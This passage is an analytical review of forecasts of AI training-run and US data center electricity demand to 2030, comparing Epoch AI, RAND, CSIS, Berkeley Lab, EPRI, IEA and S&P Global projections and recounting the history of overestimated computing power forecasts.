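The largest runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 MW, but the published range is easiest to reproduce from a slightly lower starting point. Epoch AI fitted a trend to models that had ranked among the five largest of their time, then shifted it upward to approximate the record run instead of a typical one. The adjusted trend stood at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from there give:

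80 MW × 2.2⁵ = 4.1 GW

80 MW × 2.6⁵ = 9.5 GW

80 MW × 2.9⁵ = 16.4 GW

Starting the calculation from Grok 3's 150 MW would give a range of 8 to 31 GW. But Grok 3 set a record well above the trend, which makes it a poor baseline for a forecast.

The formula also shows how much each assumption matters. The table varies one rate at a time across Epoch AI's range and keeps the other two in the middle of theirs. With all three in the middle, the formula gives 9 GW.

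| Rate that changes | Values | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.6-fold to 4.9-fold a year | 4 to 19 GW |
| Energy efficiency | 52% to 33% a year | 6 to 13 GW |
| Run length | 20% to 10% a year | 7 to 11 GW |

Compute growth has by far the largest effect. It alone can move the result from one end of the published range to the other, even though its confidence interval covers only uncertainty about the past trend, not a future break in it.

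Run length has a smaller effect within Epoch AI's range, but it is the main reason the forecast exceeds the historical trend. If runs kept lengthening by 50% a year, the same calculation would give only about 2.4 GW. Once companies can no longer lengthen their runs, they must either expand their clusters faster than before or accept slower growth in compute. Power reaches 16 GW only if they expand faster and efficiency improves by just 33% or so a year. If they keep enlarging their clusters at the historical rate, power grows 2.2-fold a year and reaches 4 GW, while compute growth slows to about 3.6-fold a year.

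Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and includes the 2.2-fold trend as a more conservative forecast. The lower end of the range is better supported because it assumes only that companies will continue what they have been doing. In its summary of the forecast, Epoch AI adds that it did not model limits on electricity supply in detail, and that growth near the upper end may not be feasible by 2030.

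Efficiency raises a similar difficulty. If chips became much more efficient, companies might do more computing with the same power, as Aschenbrenner expected. Epoch AI thinks compute growth would still stay near its usual rate for a while, because a bigger run also needs more training data and more preliminary experiments.

### The trend in AI supercomputers

Counting clusters directly avoids any assumption about run length. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers single-campus systems from 2019 to early 2025 and bases its growth rates on 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, with roughly half the growth coming from more chips and half from better ones. Energy efficiency improved 1.34-fold a year, and power needs about doubled each year.

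EPRI gives the exact growth in power as 1.95-fold, or 1.88-fold when calculated by dividing the growth in performance by the growth in efficiency. Both are below the 2.2-fold low end of the training forecast. However, the data include government machines for scientific research, and the performance of public-sector systems grew 1.9-fold a year, compared with 2.7-fold for company systems. The dataset also covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

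The supercomputer trend has slower growth but still leads to 9 GW in June 2030, more than twice the low end of the training forecast, because it starts from a higher point. By March 2025 Colossus had doubled in size to 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW, almost four times the 80 MW baseline for training runs. That baseline describes models that companies have already released, so it lags behind the newest clusters by at least several months. Starting from 80 MW, the supercomputer trend would reach only about 2.3 GW in five years.

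Much of the gap with Aschenbrenner's forecast also comes from the starting point. His trend passes through about 320 MW in 2025, close to the actual size of Colossus. A cluster that started at 80 MW and grew at his rate of 3.2-fold a year would reach 25 GW after five years, rather than 100 GW.

### From one training run to 50 gigawatts nationwide

Epoch AI's national estimate begins with a rough count of existing capacity. By mid-2024, Nvidia and Google had supplied chips equal to about 4 million H100s, which would need 6 GW at 1,500 watts each. The RAND Corporation, a US research organization, estimated 10.7 GW worldwide at the start of 2025. Epoch AI settled on 10 GW and assigned half of it to the United States. That share is uncertain because the United States accounts for 45% of data center electricity use worldwide but about 75% of the performance in the supercomputer dataset.

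It then projected the total in four ways.

| Basis for the projection | Yearly growth rate | World in 2030 | United States in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth in installed Nvidia computing, adjusted for efficiency | 64% | 120 GW | 60 GW |
| Fast growth in chip production | 70% | 140 GW | 70 GW |
| Big cloud companies' investment keeps growing at its 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW | 50 GW |
| Investment grows as Bloomberg Intelligence expects | 5% | 60 GW | 30 GW |

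In the last two rows, the growth rate applies to the money invested each year, so capacity can grow quickly even when spending barely rises. Epoch AI estimates that the $371 billion expected for 2025 could pay for about 10 GW. The US estimate of more than 50 GW therefore depends on spending continuing to grow quickly. If spending levels off, US capacity still reaches about 30 GW. The 100 GW in the third row looks too low, because a footnote describes adding 14 GW in 2025 and 40% more each year through 2029, which comes to about 160 GW.

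More recent data suggest that the 50 GW forecast is low. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts worldwide AI capacity at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, but 64% growth from the original baseline would have given only about 16 GW. Some of the difference is probably because the baseline was too low, since capacity would otherwise have tripled within a year. If half of the 30 GW was in the United States, capacity there would have to grow about 27% a year to reach 50 GW by the end of 2030, far less than in any recent year.

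### The 2024 study of limits to scaling

Epoch AI made an earlier version of the power calculation in 2024 in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which examines whether training compute could keep growing 4-fold a year until the end of the decade. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations, about 10,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

The calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model trained on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including all supporting equipment, that cluster needed 27 MW. A run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama cluster, or roughly 6 GW. This is within the later range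 of 4 to 16 GW.

Epoch AI then estimated how much power a company could obtain. Its estimate for a single campus was 1 to 5 GW, based on projects under discussion and on the growth of data centers in northern Virginia, the largest US hub. It thought even a local network of sites was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, close to its projection for all data centers in northern Virginia.

Epoch AI estimated a range of 2 to 45 GW for a training run spread across the country. It started with 40 GW of total US data center capacity and assumed this would grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The company with the most capacity might control a third of that and devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 GW. The range is wide because small changes in the growth rates greatly change the capacity left for AI.

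The shares provide a check on the later forecast. If one run can use at most about 26% of national AI capacity, a 4 GW run requires a national capacity of about 15 GW, and a 16 GW run requires more than 60 GW.

Epoch AI compared power with three other possible limits: the supply of chips, the supply of training data, and latency, the unavoidable delay as data passes through a model and between chips. Latency limits the size of a training run because its many steps must happen in order, and each step takes longer with a larger model. The table gives the largest run that each limit would allow, as a multiple of GPT-4's compute.

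| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several regions | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chip production | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Latency | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Companies seemed likely to reach the limit on power first, then the limit on chips. The limit on data was the most uncertain, because Epoch AI could estimate only roughly how much good image, video and audio material exists, how efficiently models could encode it and how much they would learn from it. The estimate leaves out AI-generated material, which might extend the supply considerably.

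Power was the first constraint largely because Epoch AI cautiously assumed that supply would not grow beyond what utilities and independent analysts had forecast, although it thought companies could afford much more. It estimated that by 2030 the infrastructure to power a chip would cost about 40% as much as the chip. It also considered power easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry is less concentrated and could add 100 GW with three to five years of planning. The obstacles it identified were slow grid connections, long waits for transformers, and transmission lines that take about ten years to build.

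Epoch AI has since become more optimistic about supply. In October 2025, its *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a 10 GW training run using spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants and judged it technically feasible, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. In December 2025, Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. In September 2026, it found that the record power capacity of a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. That is slightly faster than the historical trend for training runs and near the bottom of the forecast range.

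### RAND and CSIS

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) extrapolates from the growth in chip supply instead of the growth in training runs. It estimates that AI data centers worldwide could need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The 2030 figure is more than twice the highest of Epoch AI's four projections, even though RAND took its 70% growth rate from Epoch AI's 2024 study and one of the four projections uses the same rate.

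RAND's and Epoch AI's figures seem to differ because RAND applied the 70% growth to the capacity added each year rather than to total capacity. If companies added 10 GW in 2025 to RAND's 10.7 GW, and each later year's addition was 70% larger than the last, capacity would reach 67 GW at the end of 2027, 116 GW in 2028 and 341 GW in 2030. RAND's own figures are 68, 117 and 327 GW. Epoch AI applied the 70% to total capacity, and for five years rather than six, which gives 140 GW.

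RAND's method is reasonable for the first few years, when new chips greatly outnumber old ones. Epoch AI later estimated 30 GW at the end of 2025, above the 21 GW that RAND's figures imply. By 2030, however, RAND's projection would require companies to install well over 100 GW in a single year. A comparison by McGeady (2025), then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), shows how unusual this projection is among forecasts. For example, the consultancy McKinsey expected all the world's data centers, including those that do no AI work, to need 171 to 219 GW in 2030.

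RAND's estimate for individual sites is much closer to Epoch AI's. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's projection that training could demand up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, if compute keeps growing at its current rate.

CSIS began with money. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* projects investment in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, and works out how many chips the money would buy and how much power they would need. It has three scenarios, which differ in how long the investment boom that began in 2023 lasts:

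- Eight years or more, on the model of the Second Industrial Revolution, when electricity and cheap steel transformed production.
- Five years, like the spread of personal computers, with rapid investment until 2028.
- Two years, like the dot-com boom.

In the longest boom scenario, US generative AI needs 84 GW in 2030, up from 4 GW in 2024. CSIS describes this as adding another Texas to the grid, since ERCOT's peak demand was 85 GW in 2024. Cumulative investment reaches $2.35 trillion. The power needed per H100-equivalent falls from 1,400 watts to 249, an efficiency gain of about 33% a year, which matches Epoch AI's lower value. Because chips wear out over five years, the total is less than the sum of each year's additions.

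CSIS included the two-year boom mainly as a check on its assumptions. That boom would have ended around late 2025, but the largest sites kept getting bigger into 2026. The other two scenarios do not diverge until 2028, so we can't yet tell which is more accurate. Majkut (2025), one of the CSIS researchers, later restated the high case, in which yearly US investment in AI data centers grows from $125 billion in 2024 to nearly $2 trillion by 2030.

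CSIS's 84 GW implies growth of about 66% a year, very close to the 64% and 70% in Epoch AI's faster projections. This agreement gives those projections some support because CSIS derived its figure from investment data. RAND's projection is less independent. It uses Epoch AI's growth rate, and two of its authors, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, also wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* with Epoch AI researchers.

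### Could cheaper training break the trend?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 rivaled some of OpenAI's models at a much lower cost. DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 405B on standard tests, although DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute and only around 3 MW of power. If companies can get the same results with a tenth of the compute, they may not need gigawatt clusters.

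EPRI replies that training has been getting more efficient all along. Over the past decade, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. Companies used these gains to build more capable models, and total compute still grew fourfold a year. At the usual pace, a tenfold reduction takes about two years, so DeepSeek's advance was fast but not unprecedented. After R1 came out, every large US cloud company announced a substantial increase in AI investment for 2025. CSIS makes the same argument and cites the $500 billion Stargate project.

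A separate doubt is that companies might spend their money on serving users instead of on larger training runs, because reasoning models improve when they do more computing for each answer. Epoch AI answers that reasoning models need training too, and that this training also improves with scale. Companies that spend a lot on answering questions also have more reason to invest in training, because they gain more from a model that answers efficiently.

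This history is good evidence that efficiency alone will not stop the growth. It is weaker evidence about 2030, because companies have so far made these choices at much lower prices. If extra compute stopped producing better models, more efficient methods would only bring companies to that point sooner. Epoch AI saw little sign of such a limit in 2025, but did not rule out a slowdown before 2030. It considers it almost certain that 4-fold growth will end by the 2030s.

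The construction of large new sites does not prove that training runs will reach 4 to 16 gigawatts, because the owners can use the sites for other work. Amazon designed its Indiana campus so that a single training run could use all of it, but may divide it among smaller models and customers if runs that large prove unnecessary.

Cost is a stronger reason than DeepSeek to doubt that training runs will reach 4 to 16 gigawatts. xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. At Stargate's announced price of about $57 per watt, a 4 GW cluster would cost about $230 billion and a 16 GW cluster about $910 billion. The 16 GW figure is roughly two and a half times what the big cloud companies together were expected to invest in AI data centers in 2025.

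## National projections from Berkeley Lab and EPRI

The national totals so far come from forecasts of how fast AI training runs grow, how many AI chips companies buy or how much they invest in AI. EPRI and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, have instead projected the electricity use of all US data centers, including the many that store files, stream video or run ordinary business software. Berkeley Lab counts the equipment that goes into data centers, while EPRI counts the buildings and estimates how many of the planned ones developers will finish.

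US data centers used about 190 TWh in 2024. Berkeley Lab's reference case for 2030 is 649 TWh, and EPRI's scenarios run from about 380 to 790 TWh.

### From server shipments to electricity use

Smith and colleagues begin with forecasts of shipments of servers, or individual computers, to US data centers. Berkeley Lab obtains these forecasts from market research firms, mainly the International Data Corporation (IDC). Most AI servers contain several accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once. In 2024, 73% of the accelerators shipped were graphics processing units (GPUs) such as Nvidia's H100. The rest were ASICs, custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own use. IDC expects accelerator shipments to grow from about 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.

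Shipments add to the installed base, which is the number of servers in operation:

Installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments − retirements

Each server retires after a fixed number of years. In the reference case, servers with accelerators last five years, so those running in 2030 are the ones shipped from 2026 to 2030.

The next step is to estimate how much power each server draws. A server's rated power is the most it could draw with every component at its limit, and real servers rarely reach it. Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe measurements in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* of H100 servers that drew about three-quarters of their rated power during training. They chose 70% as a typical operating level because some jobs use the chips less intensively. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power.

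Utilization has a narrower meaning here than it does for a whole site. It is how hard a server works over the year, as a share of the most computing it could do. The average power then follows:

Average power = utilization × operating power + (1 − utilization) × idle power

For each type of server, Smith and colleagues multiply the average power by the number installed and by 8,760 hours to get a year's energy use. They then add up all the types, include storage and networking equipment, and multiply by PUE to account for cooling and electrical losses.

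### A worked example

A server with eight H100s and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts can run training or inference, which is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Smith and colleagues assume 80% utilization for training but only 20% for inference by 2030. Their inference figure is low because operators must install enough servers for peak demand, and many of those servers are mostly idle the rest of the time. The last column shows their case for higher inference energy.

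| | Training | Inference | Inference, high-energy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating power | 7.14 kW | 7.14 kW | 7.14 kW |
| Idle power | 2.04 kW | 2.04 kW | 3.06 kW |
| Utilization | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| Average power | 6.12 kW | 3.06 kW | 4.28 kW |
| Yearly energy, at a PUE of 1.136 | 61 MWh | 30 MWh | 43 MWh |

If companies bought 200,000 of these servers every year and kept each for five years, a million would be in operation at any time. Used for inference, they would consume 30 TWh a year. If the servers lasted only four years, 800,000 would be in operation and would consume 24 TWh a year.

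The inference server does a quarter as much computing as the training server but uses half as much electricity. More than half of that electricity goes to idling.

The same method applies to the national fleet. Smith and colleagues assign 20% of AI server power in 2030 to training and 80% to inference, which makes the average utilization 32% and the average draw 36% of rated power. They expect nearly 19 million AI servers by then, each drawing a little over 2 kilowatts on average. Together they would use about 357 TWh, or 55% of the 649 TWh total, before cooling.

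In this projection, training's share of AI server power falls from 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. If the 20% refers to capacity, training's share of the electricity is closer to a third, because training servers run at higher utilization. All US training would then draw an average of 8 to 14 GW before cooling, too little to include a single 100 GW cluster.

The cooling figures are harder to reconcile. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of 1.136 for AI facilities in 2030 but an average of 1.36 for all data centers. AI servers account for about three-quarters of the electricity that reaches computing equipment, so the PUE for everything else would have to be about 2 to produce that average. The average for all US data centers was already down to 1.55 in 2018. If the non-AI equipment had that PUE in 2030, the national total would be about 590 TWh instead of 649.

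### The reference case and its alternatives

Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016 and 76 TWh in 2018. Smith and colleagues estimate 192 TWh for 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. In their reference case, consumption grows by 22% in 2025, 29% in 2026 and about 21% a year after that, reaching roughly 234 TWh in 2025, 302 TWh in 2026 and 464 TWh in 2028.

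National statistics provide a rough check on the first two years. Data centers would have added 42 TWh in 2025, when total US demand grew by 116 TWh. They would add another 68 TWh in 2026, when EIA's October forecast implies total growth of about 90 TWh. That would leave only about 22 TWh for all other growth in 2026, including the extra demand from a hot summer.

Smith and colleagues test the reference case by changing one or two assumptions at a time.

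| Case | What changes | Use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | | 649 TWh | |
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | Four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High inference energy | Idle power and inference utilization both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
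| All low values together | | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All high values together | | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

The case with fewer accelerators allows for two possible overestimates in the reference case. IDC has repeatedly lowered its forecasts of chip numbers and may do so again. The reference case also assumes that every custom chip in the world is in the US, because IDC has no separate US figure, although Google runs some of its chips in Europe and Asia. The case with more custom chips is closer to the forecasts of Omdia, another research firm, which expects many more of them. It has little effect because custom chips are a minority of all accelerators.

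Some industry experts say that some AI chips last one to three years under heavy use, but other chips have run for well over five. Smith and colleagues keep shipments the same in the short-lifetime case, assuming that buyers have already allowed for how long their chips will last, so a shorter life means fewer servers in operation. If companies instead bought replacements for chips that failed early, much of the 9% reduction would disappear.

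Inference has the largest effect because it accounts for most AI servers and because those servers spend much of their time idle. Raising idle power from 20% to 30% of rated power increases an inference server's electricity use by 27%, raising utilization from 20% to 30% increases it by 17%, and doing both increases it by 40%. Training servers' electricity use changes much less, so the average for all AI servers rises by 28%.

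Both assumptions depend mostly on what experts told Berkeley Lab. For idle power, at least one set of measurements showed an H100 server idling at about 18% of its rated power, and a hardware architect at a major chip company supported the 20% figure. But operators can keep servers in a more active state so they respond faster, and some experts thought idle power could reach 50% in practice. If all AI servers idled at 50%, the national total would be roughly 900 TWh, above the upper bound of 843 TWh.

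The 20% utilization figure is also open to doubt. It assumes that demand follows people's daily habits, as it does for a chatbot. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) points out that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can run without anyone waiting for an answer. Operators could therefore give agents work at night, when fewer people are using chatbots. Google has also reported "100% utilization" of eight-year-old AI chips. Smith and colleagues cite this as evidence that chips last a long time, but it is also evidence against widespread idling, unless Google counts a chip as used whenever a customer has reserved it.

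The outer lower bound of 521 TWh combines all the low values, and the outer upper bound of 843 TWh combines all the high ones, with slightly wider ranges for lifetime and training utilization. Smith and colleagues describe these bounds as a stress test and think it unlikely that every assumption would be wrong in the same direction. They assign no probability to the range. The range also omits some uncertainties, such as PUE and the 70% operating level, which they varied in 2024.

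### From 649 TWh to 148 GW

At 50% utilization, the average draw of 74 GW in 2030 requires 148 GW of interconnection capacity. The same calculation gives 44 GW for 2024, so capacity would need to grow by about 17 GW a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 50% utilization. The same energy would require 123 GW at 60% utilization and 185 GW at 40%. Data center companies are trying to raise utilization with new power system designs and better demand management, which would let them run more computing on the same connection.

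Energy use can rise without requiring more capacity. The case with high inference energy has the same servers in the same buildings as the reference case, so it still needs 148 GW. The buildings would use about 60% of that capacity instead of 50%.

The server assumptions allow a rough check of the 148 GW total. If AI servers draw 36% of their rated power on average, their combined rated power in 2030 is about 113 GW, or 129 GW with cooling. That would leave only 19 GW for all other equipment, which uses more than that on average. At the 70% operating level, the AI servers need about 90 GW with cooling, which leaves 58 GW. The total is reasonable if operators size their connections for the power servers normally draw when working, but too low if they size them for full rated power.

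Neither number measures how much generation the country must build. Smith and colleagues note that serving a new customer may require more or less generating capacity than the connection it requests, and that some data centers will build their own plants instead of connecting to the grid.

### Fewer chips, more power per chip

Shehabi and colleagues had projected 325 to 580 TWh for 2028, which they converted to 74 to 132 GW assuming the same 50% utilization. The new reference case is 464 TWh for that year, near the middle of the old range. Several inputs changed a great deal between the two projections, but the changes partly canceled out.

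In its recent releases, IDC cut its forecasts of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half, but over the second half of 2025 it raised its forecasts of revenue from those chips. Manufacturers are selling fewer units, but each one is larger, more expensive and uses more power. Some of the drop comes from a change in what IDC counts as a unit. It now forecasts high-end GPUs as equivalents of Nvidia's B300, because the supply of dies, the pieces of silicon inside each chip, limits production. If Nvidia puts twice as much silicon in a future chip, IDC counts it as two. Power use rises roughly with the amount of silicon, so the energy estimate can be right even if the number of chips is wrong.

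Berkeley Lab also added custom chips, which the earlier report had left out, and cut its assumed utilization of inference servers in 2030 from 40% to 20%. The lower utilization alone reduces an inference server's electricity use by a quarter. At 40% utilization, the new reference case would be roughly 755 TWh.

The 192 TWh estimate for 2024 is at the low end of what Shehabi and colleagues had expected, partly because manufacturers shipped fewer GPUs in 2023 and 2024 than IDC had first reported. The revised estimate for 2023 is about 168 TWh, down from 176 TWh. Berkeley Lab had also made a forecast in 2016, before AI servers were common.

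### EPRI's count of sites

EPRI's first national projection, *Powering Intelligence* (2024), had four scenarios, in which data center electricity use grew at a constant 3.7%, 5%, 10% or 15% a year. Data centers would use between 4.6% and 9.1% of US electricity in 2030 under these scenarios. In the fastest, their use would rise from 152 TWh in 2023 to 403 TWh in 2030, according to Energy Central.

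For their new projection in *Powering Intelligence 2026*, Wilson, Blanford and colleagues (2026) collected data on each state's data centers that are operating, under construction or announced. Their three scenarios differ in how many of the unfinished sites are operating by 2030 (EPRI, *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026).

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
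|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The method works for 2030 because a large data center takes several years to plan and build, so most of the sites that could open by then are already known. EPRI considers it much less useful for later years, when demand will depend on projects that nobody has announced yet. EPRI also treats a project's announced size as a sign of future demand rather than a forecast of peak demand, because new sites fill up over several years and their actual peaks are usually well below the stated maximum.

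*Powering Intelligence*, a shorter brief by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues on the same study, gives the range in physical units. US data centers had 35 to 44 GW of IT capacity in 2024 and would have 56 to 132 GW in 2030. Their annual electricity use would grow from 177–192 TWh to roughly 380–790 TWh. These figures include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out, and EPRI's capacity figures exclude cooling, so they are not directly comparable with Berkeley Lab's 148 GW. With cooling, the 2030 range becomes somewhere between 67 and 185 GW at peak.

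Dividing EPRI's energy figures by its capacity figures shows that it expects data centers to use much more of their capacity by 2030. Their average power draw, including cooling, was about 50% to 58% of IT capacity in 2024 and is projected to be 68% to 77% in 2030. If the ratio stayed at 55%, the capacity projected for 2030 would use only about 270 to 640 TWh that year.

A rise is plausible if many of the new sites are for AI training and run nearly all the time. But it conflicts with Berkeley Lab's assumption that AI servers will draw 36% of their rated power on average, or about 41% with cooling. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since an operator can install servers whose combined rated power exceeds what the building can supply. The two groups still reach similar national totals with quite different assumptions about how heavily AI hardware is used.

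EPRI says its new projections are about 60% higher than those of 2024 and attributes the increase to a surge of new projects over the previous 18 months. But the projected range has nearly doubled since the first report, in May 2024, both in terawatt-hours and as a share of US electricity. EPRI is probably comparing its new projections with a second set that it published in October 2024.

### Virginia and other states

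Data centers are spread unevenly across the states. Virginia's already use more than 20% of the state's electricity, and Blanford and colleagues project 39% to 57% by 2030. EPRI's earlier FAQ gives a range of 41% to 59%. In the medium scenario, data centers pass 20% in seven more states: Arizona, Indiana, Iowa, Nebraska, Nevada, Oregon and Wyoming. Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence* notes that data centers in Texas would use about as much electricity as Virginia's if cryptocurrency mining is included, but Texas is a much larger electricity market.

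Developers of large AI training sites are also moving to states with few data centers, such as Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico, Ohio and Pennsylvania, where they can find land and large amounts of power. EPRI projects that data centers will use more than 10% of the electricity in each of those states by 2030. Berkeley Lab's new report has no comparable state projections. Its method uses shipment forecasts to estimate how many servers the country will have, but not where buyers will install them.

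### Shares of different totals

Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh is 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, while EPRI's medium scenario is 13%. The two groups divide by different national totals, so EPRI's higher percentage does not necessarily mean more TWh.

Smith and colleagues use a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability. The forecast implies total US electricity use of about 5,500 TWh in 2030. To reach that total, use outside data centers would have to grow by 926 TWh, or 24%, in six years, after barely growing in the previous two decades. Data centers would account for only a third of total growth. EPRI's figures imply a lower national total of about 4,200 to 4,600 TWh.

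The IEA's forecast is close to EPRI's. In February 2026, the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecast that US electricity use would grow by a little over 420 TWh in five years. The US used 4,200 TWh in 2025, so this growth would bring the total to about 4,620 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 14% of that total, and its upper bound of 843 TWh would be 18%.

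### The IEA and S&P Global

The IEA expects US data centers' electricity use to grow much less than Berkeley Lab does. In 2025 it projected that they would use 425 TWh in 2030, up 130% from 2024, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*. The agency's 2026 forecasts suggest a similar figure of about 445 TWh. IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* attributes about half of the growth in US demand to data centers, which would be roughly 210 TWh on top of Berkeley Lab's estimate of 234 TWh for 2025.

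| Projection | Recent use | Use in 2030 | Average power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, reference case | 192 TWh (2024) | 649 TWh | 74 GW |
| Smith and colleagues, outer bounds | | 521–843 TWh | 59–96 GW |
| EPRI, with cryptocurrency mining | 177–192 TWh (2024) | 380–790 TWh | 43–90 GW |
| IEA, 2025 projection | About 185 TWh (2024) | 425 TWh | 49 GW |
| S&P Global | 366 TWh (2025) | 728 TWh | 83 GW |

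The gap between the IEA and Berkeley Lab projections is surprising because both start from server shipments and use data from Omdia. Smith and colleagues attribute it to different assumptions about future shipments. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers worldwide to use about 465 TWh in 2030. Berkeley Lab's AI servers would use about 405 TWh with cooling in the United States alone, which would leave little of the IEA's total for China, Europe and the rest of the world. Counting all custom chips as American explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it, because even 15% fewer accelerators of every kind would lower Berkeley Lab's total by only 71 TWh.

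S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* has a base forecast of 728 TWh in 2030. This only weakly supports Berkeley Lab's higher figure, because the two forecasts start from different estimates for 2025. S&P Global starts from 366 TWh and expects use to double in five years, while Berkeley Lab starts from 234 TWh and expects it to grow 2.8-fold. Their disagreement of 130 TWh about a year that has already ended is larger than most of the differences among Berkeley Lab's test cases. Data center owners disclose little about their electricity use, so forecasters have to estimate current as well as future use.

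### How the projections treat shortages

Berkeley Lab does not model power shortages. It counts every server as running in the year it ships, so a server waiting in a warehouse for a grid connection would still add to the total. The 649 TWh is best read as the electricity data centers would use if they could plug in everything IDC expects them to buy. A shortage might still affect the estimate indirectly, because companies that cannot get power may order fewer chips. But buyers place orders only six months to two years ahead, and beyond that IDC's forecast becomes much less certain.

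EPRI accounts for shortages only through the fraction of projects it assumes developers will complete. A project might fail for lack of power, chips, permits or money, and the scenarios do not separate these causes. A list of buildings also does not show whether manufacturers can make enough chips to fill them.

The IEA doubts that project lists are a good guide to demand. In Texas, requests to connect large customers, mostly data centers, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the record peak demand on the grid is 85 GW. Shehabi and colleagues preferred to count equipment because project lists can include sites that have not yet chosen a power provider. EPRI reduces this problem by counting at most 30% of the projects in early planning.

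Unlike Berkeley Lab, the IEA explicitly considers physical and financial limits in its central projection. In April 2026 it kept its worldwide figure for 2030 at around 950 TWh, close to the previous year's projection, even though investment had surged. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* cites slow grid connections, a shortage of memory for AI chips that could last at least through 2027, and the need for more money than technology companies can supply themselves. The agency sees more room for faster growth after 2030, once suppliers have had time to expand.

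## The case that demand forecasts are inflated

The IEA's doubts about project lists belong to an older dispute over how much electricity computing will need. In May 1999 the energy consultant Mark Mills estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity and that all digital equipment used 13%. He expected digital equipment to use half within a decade. Mills had prepared the estimate for the Greening Earth Society, a group with ties to coal suppliers. He and Peter Huber then publicized it in a Forbes article headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". The physicist Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, debated the numbers with Mills by email (Mills and Lovins, 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*).

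### The internet forecast of 1999

Koomey, then at Berkeley Lab, and several colleagues checked the estimate. Their memo, *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), cut Mills's figure for the internet by about a factor of eight, to roughly 1% of US electricity. Mills had assumed, for example, that a PC and its monitor drew 1,000 watts, when measurements showed 150 to 200. Koomey's *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) put all office, telecommunications and network equipment at about 3% of US electricity, including the energy needed to manufacture the equipment. He also noted that national electricity sales had grown more slowly since 1995, as the internet spread, than in the decade before.

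Power companies were overbuilding in the same years. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, writes that they ordered more than 225 GW of new US capacity between 1997 and 2003 because they expected demand to surge. Most of the plants proved unnecessary, investors did badly, and demand took a decade or two to catch up. (His figure of 140 GW of gas plants added in 2002 and 2003 must be too high, since developers added only 57 GW in 2002, the record year.)

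The internet forecast was probably a minor cause. The orders began two years before Mills published, and Lovins himself treats computing as only part of the growth that companies expected. Planners have also overestimated demand for reasons unrelated to computing. In the 1970s, a public power agency in Washington state began building five nuclear plants because demand in the region had grown 7% a year for two decades. It finished one, and in 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Stephen Bessasparis, an energy consultant, describes the case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) and notes that some customers there still pay for reactors that never ran.

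Lovins also cites a review by RMI, a clean energy research group he co-founded. The review found that from 2006 to 2023 US utilities overestimated demand by an average of 8% in five-year forecasts and 17% in ten-year forecasts. Most of those years fall within the long plateau in demand, so the review is less useful for judging forecasts made when growth returns.

### Lovins's case against the AI forecasts

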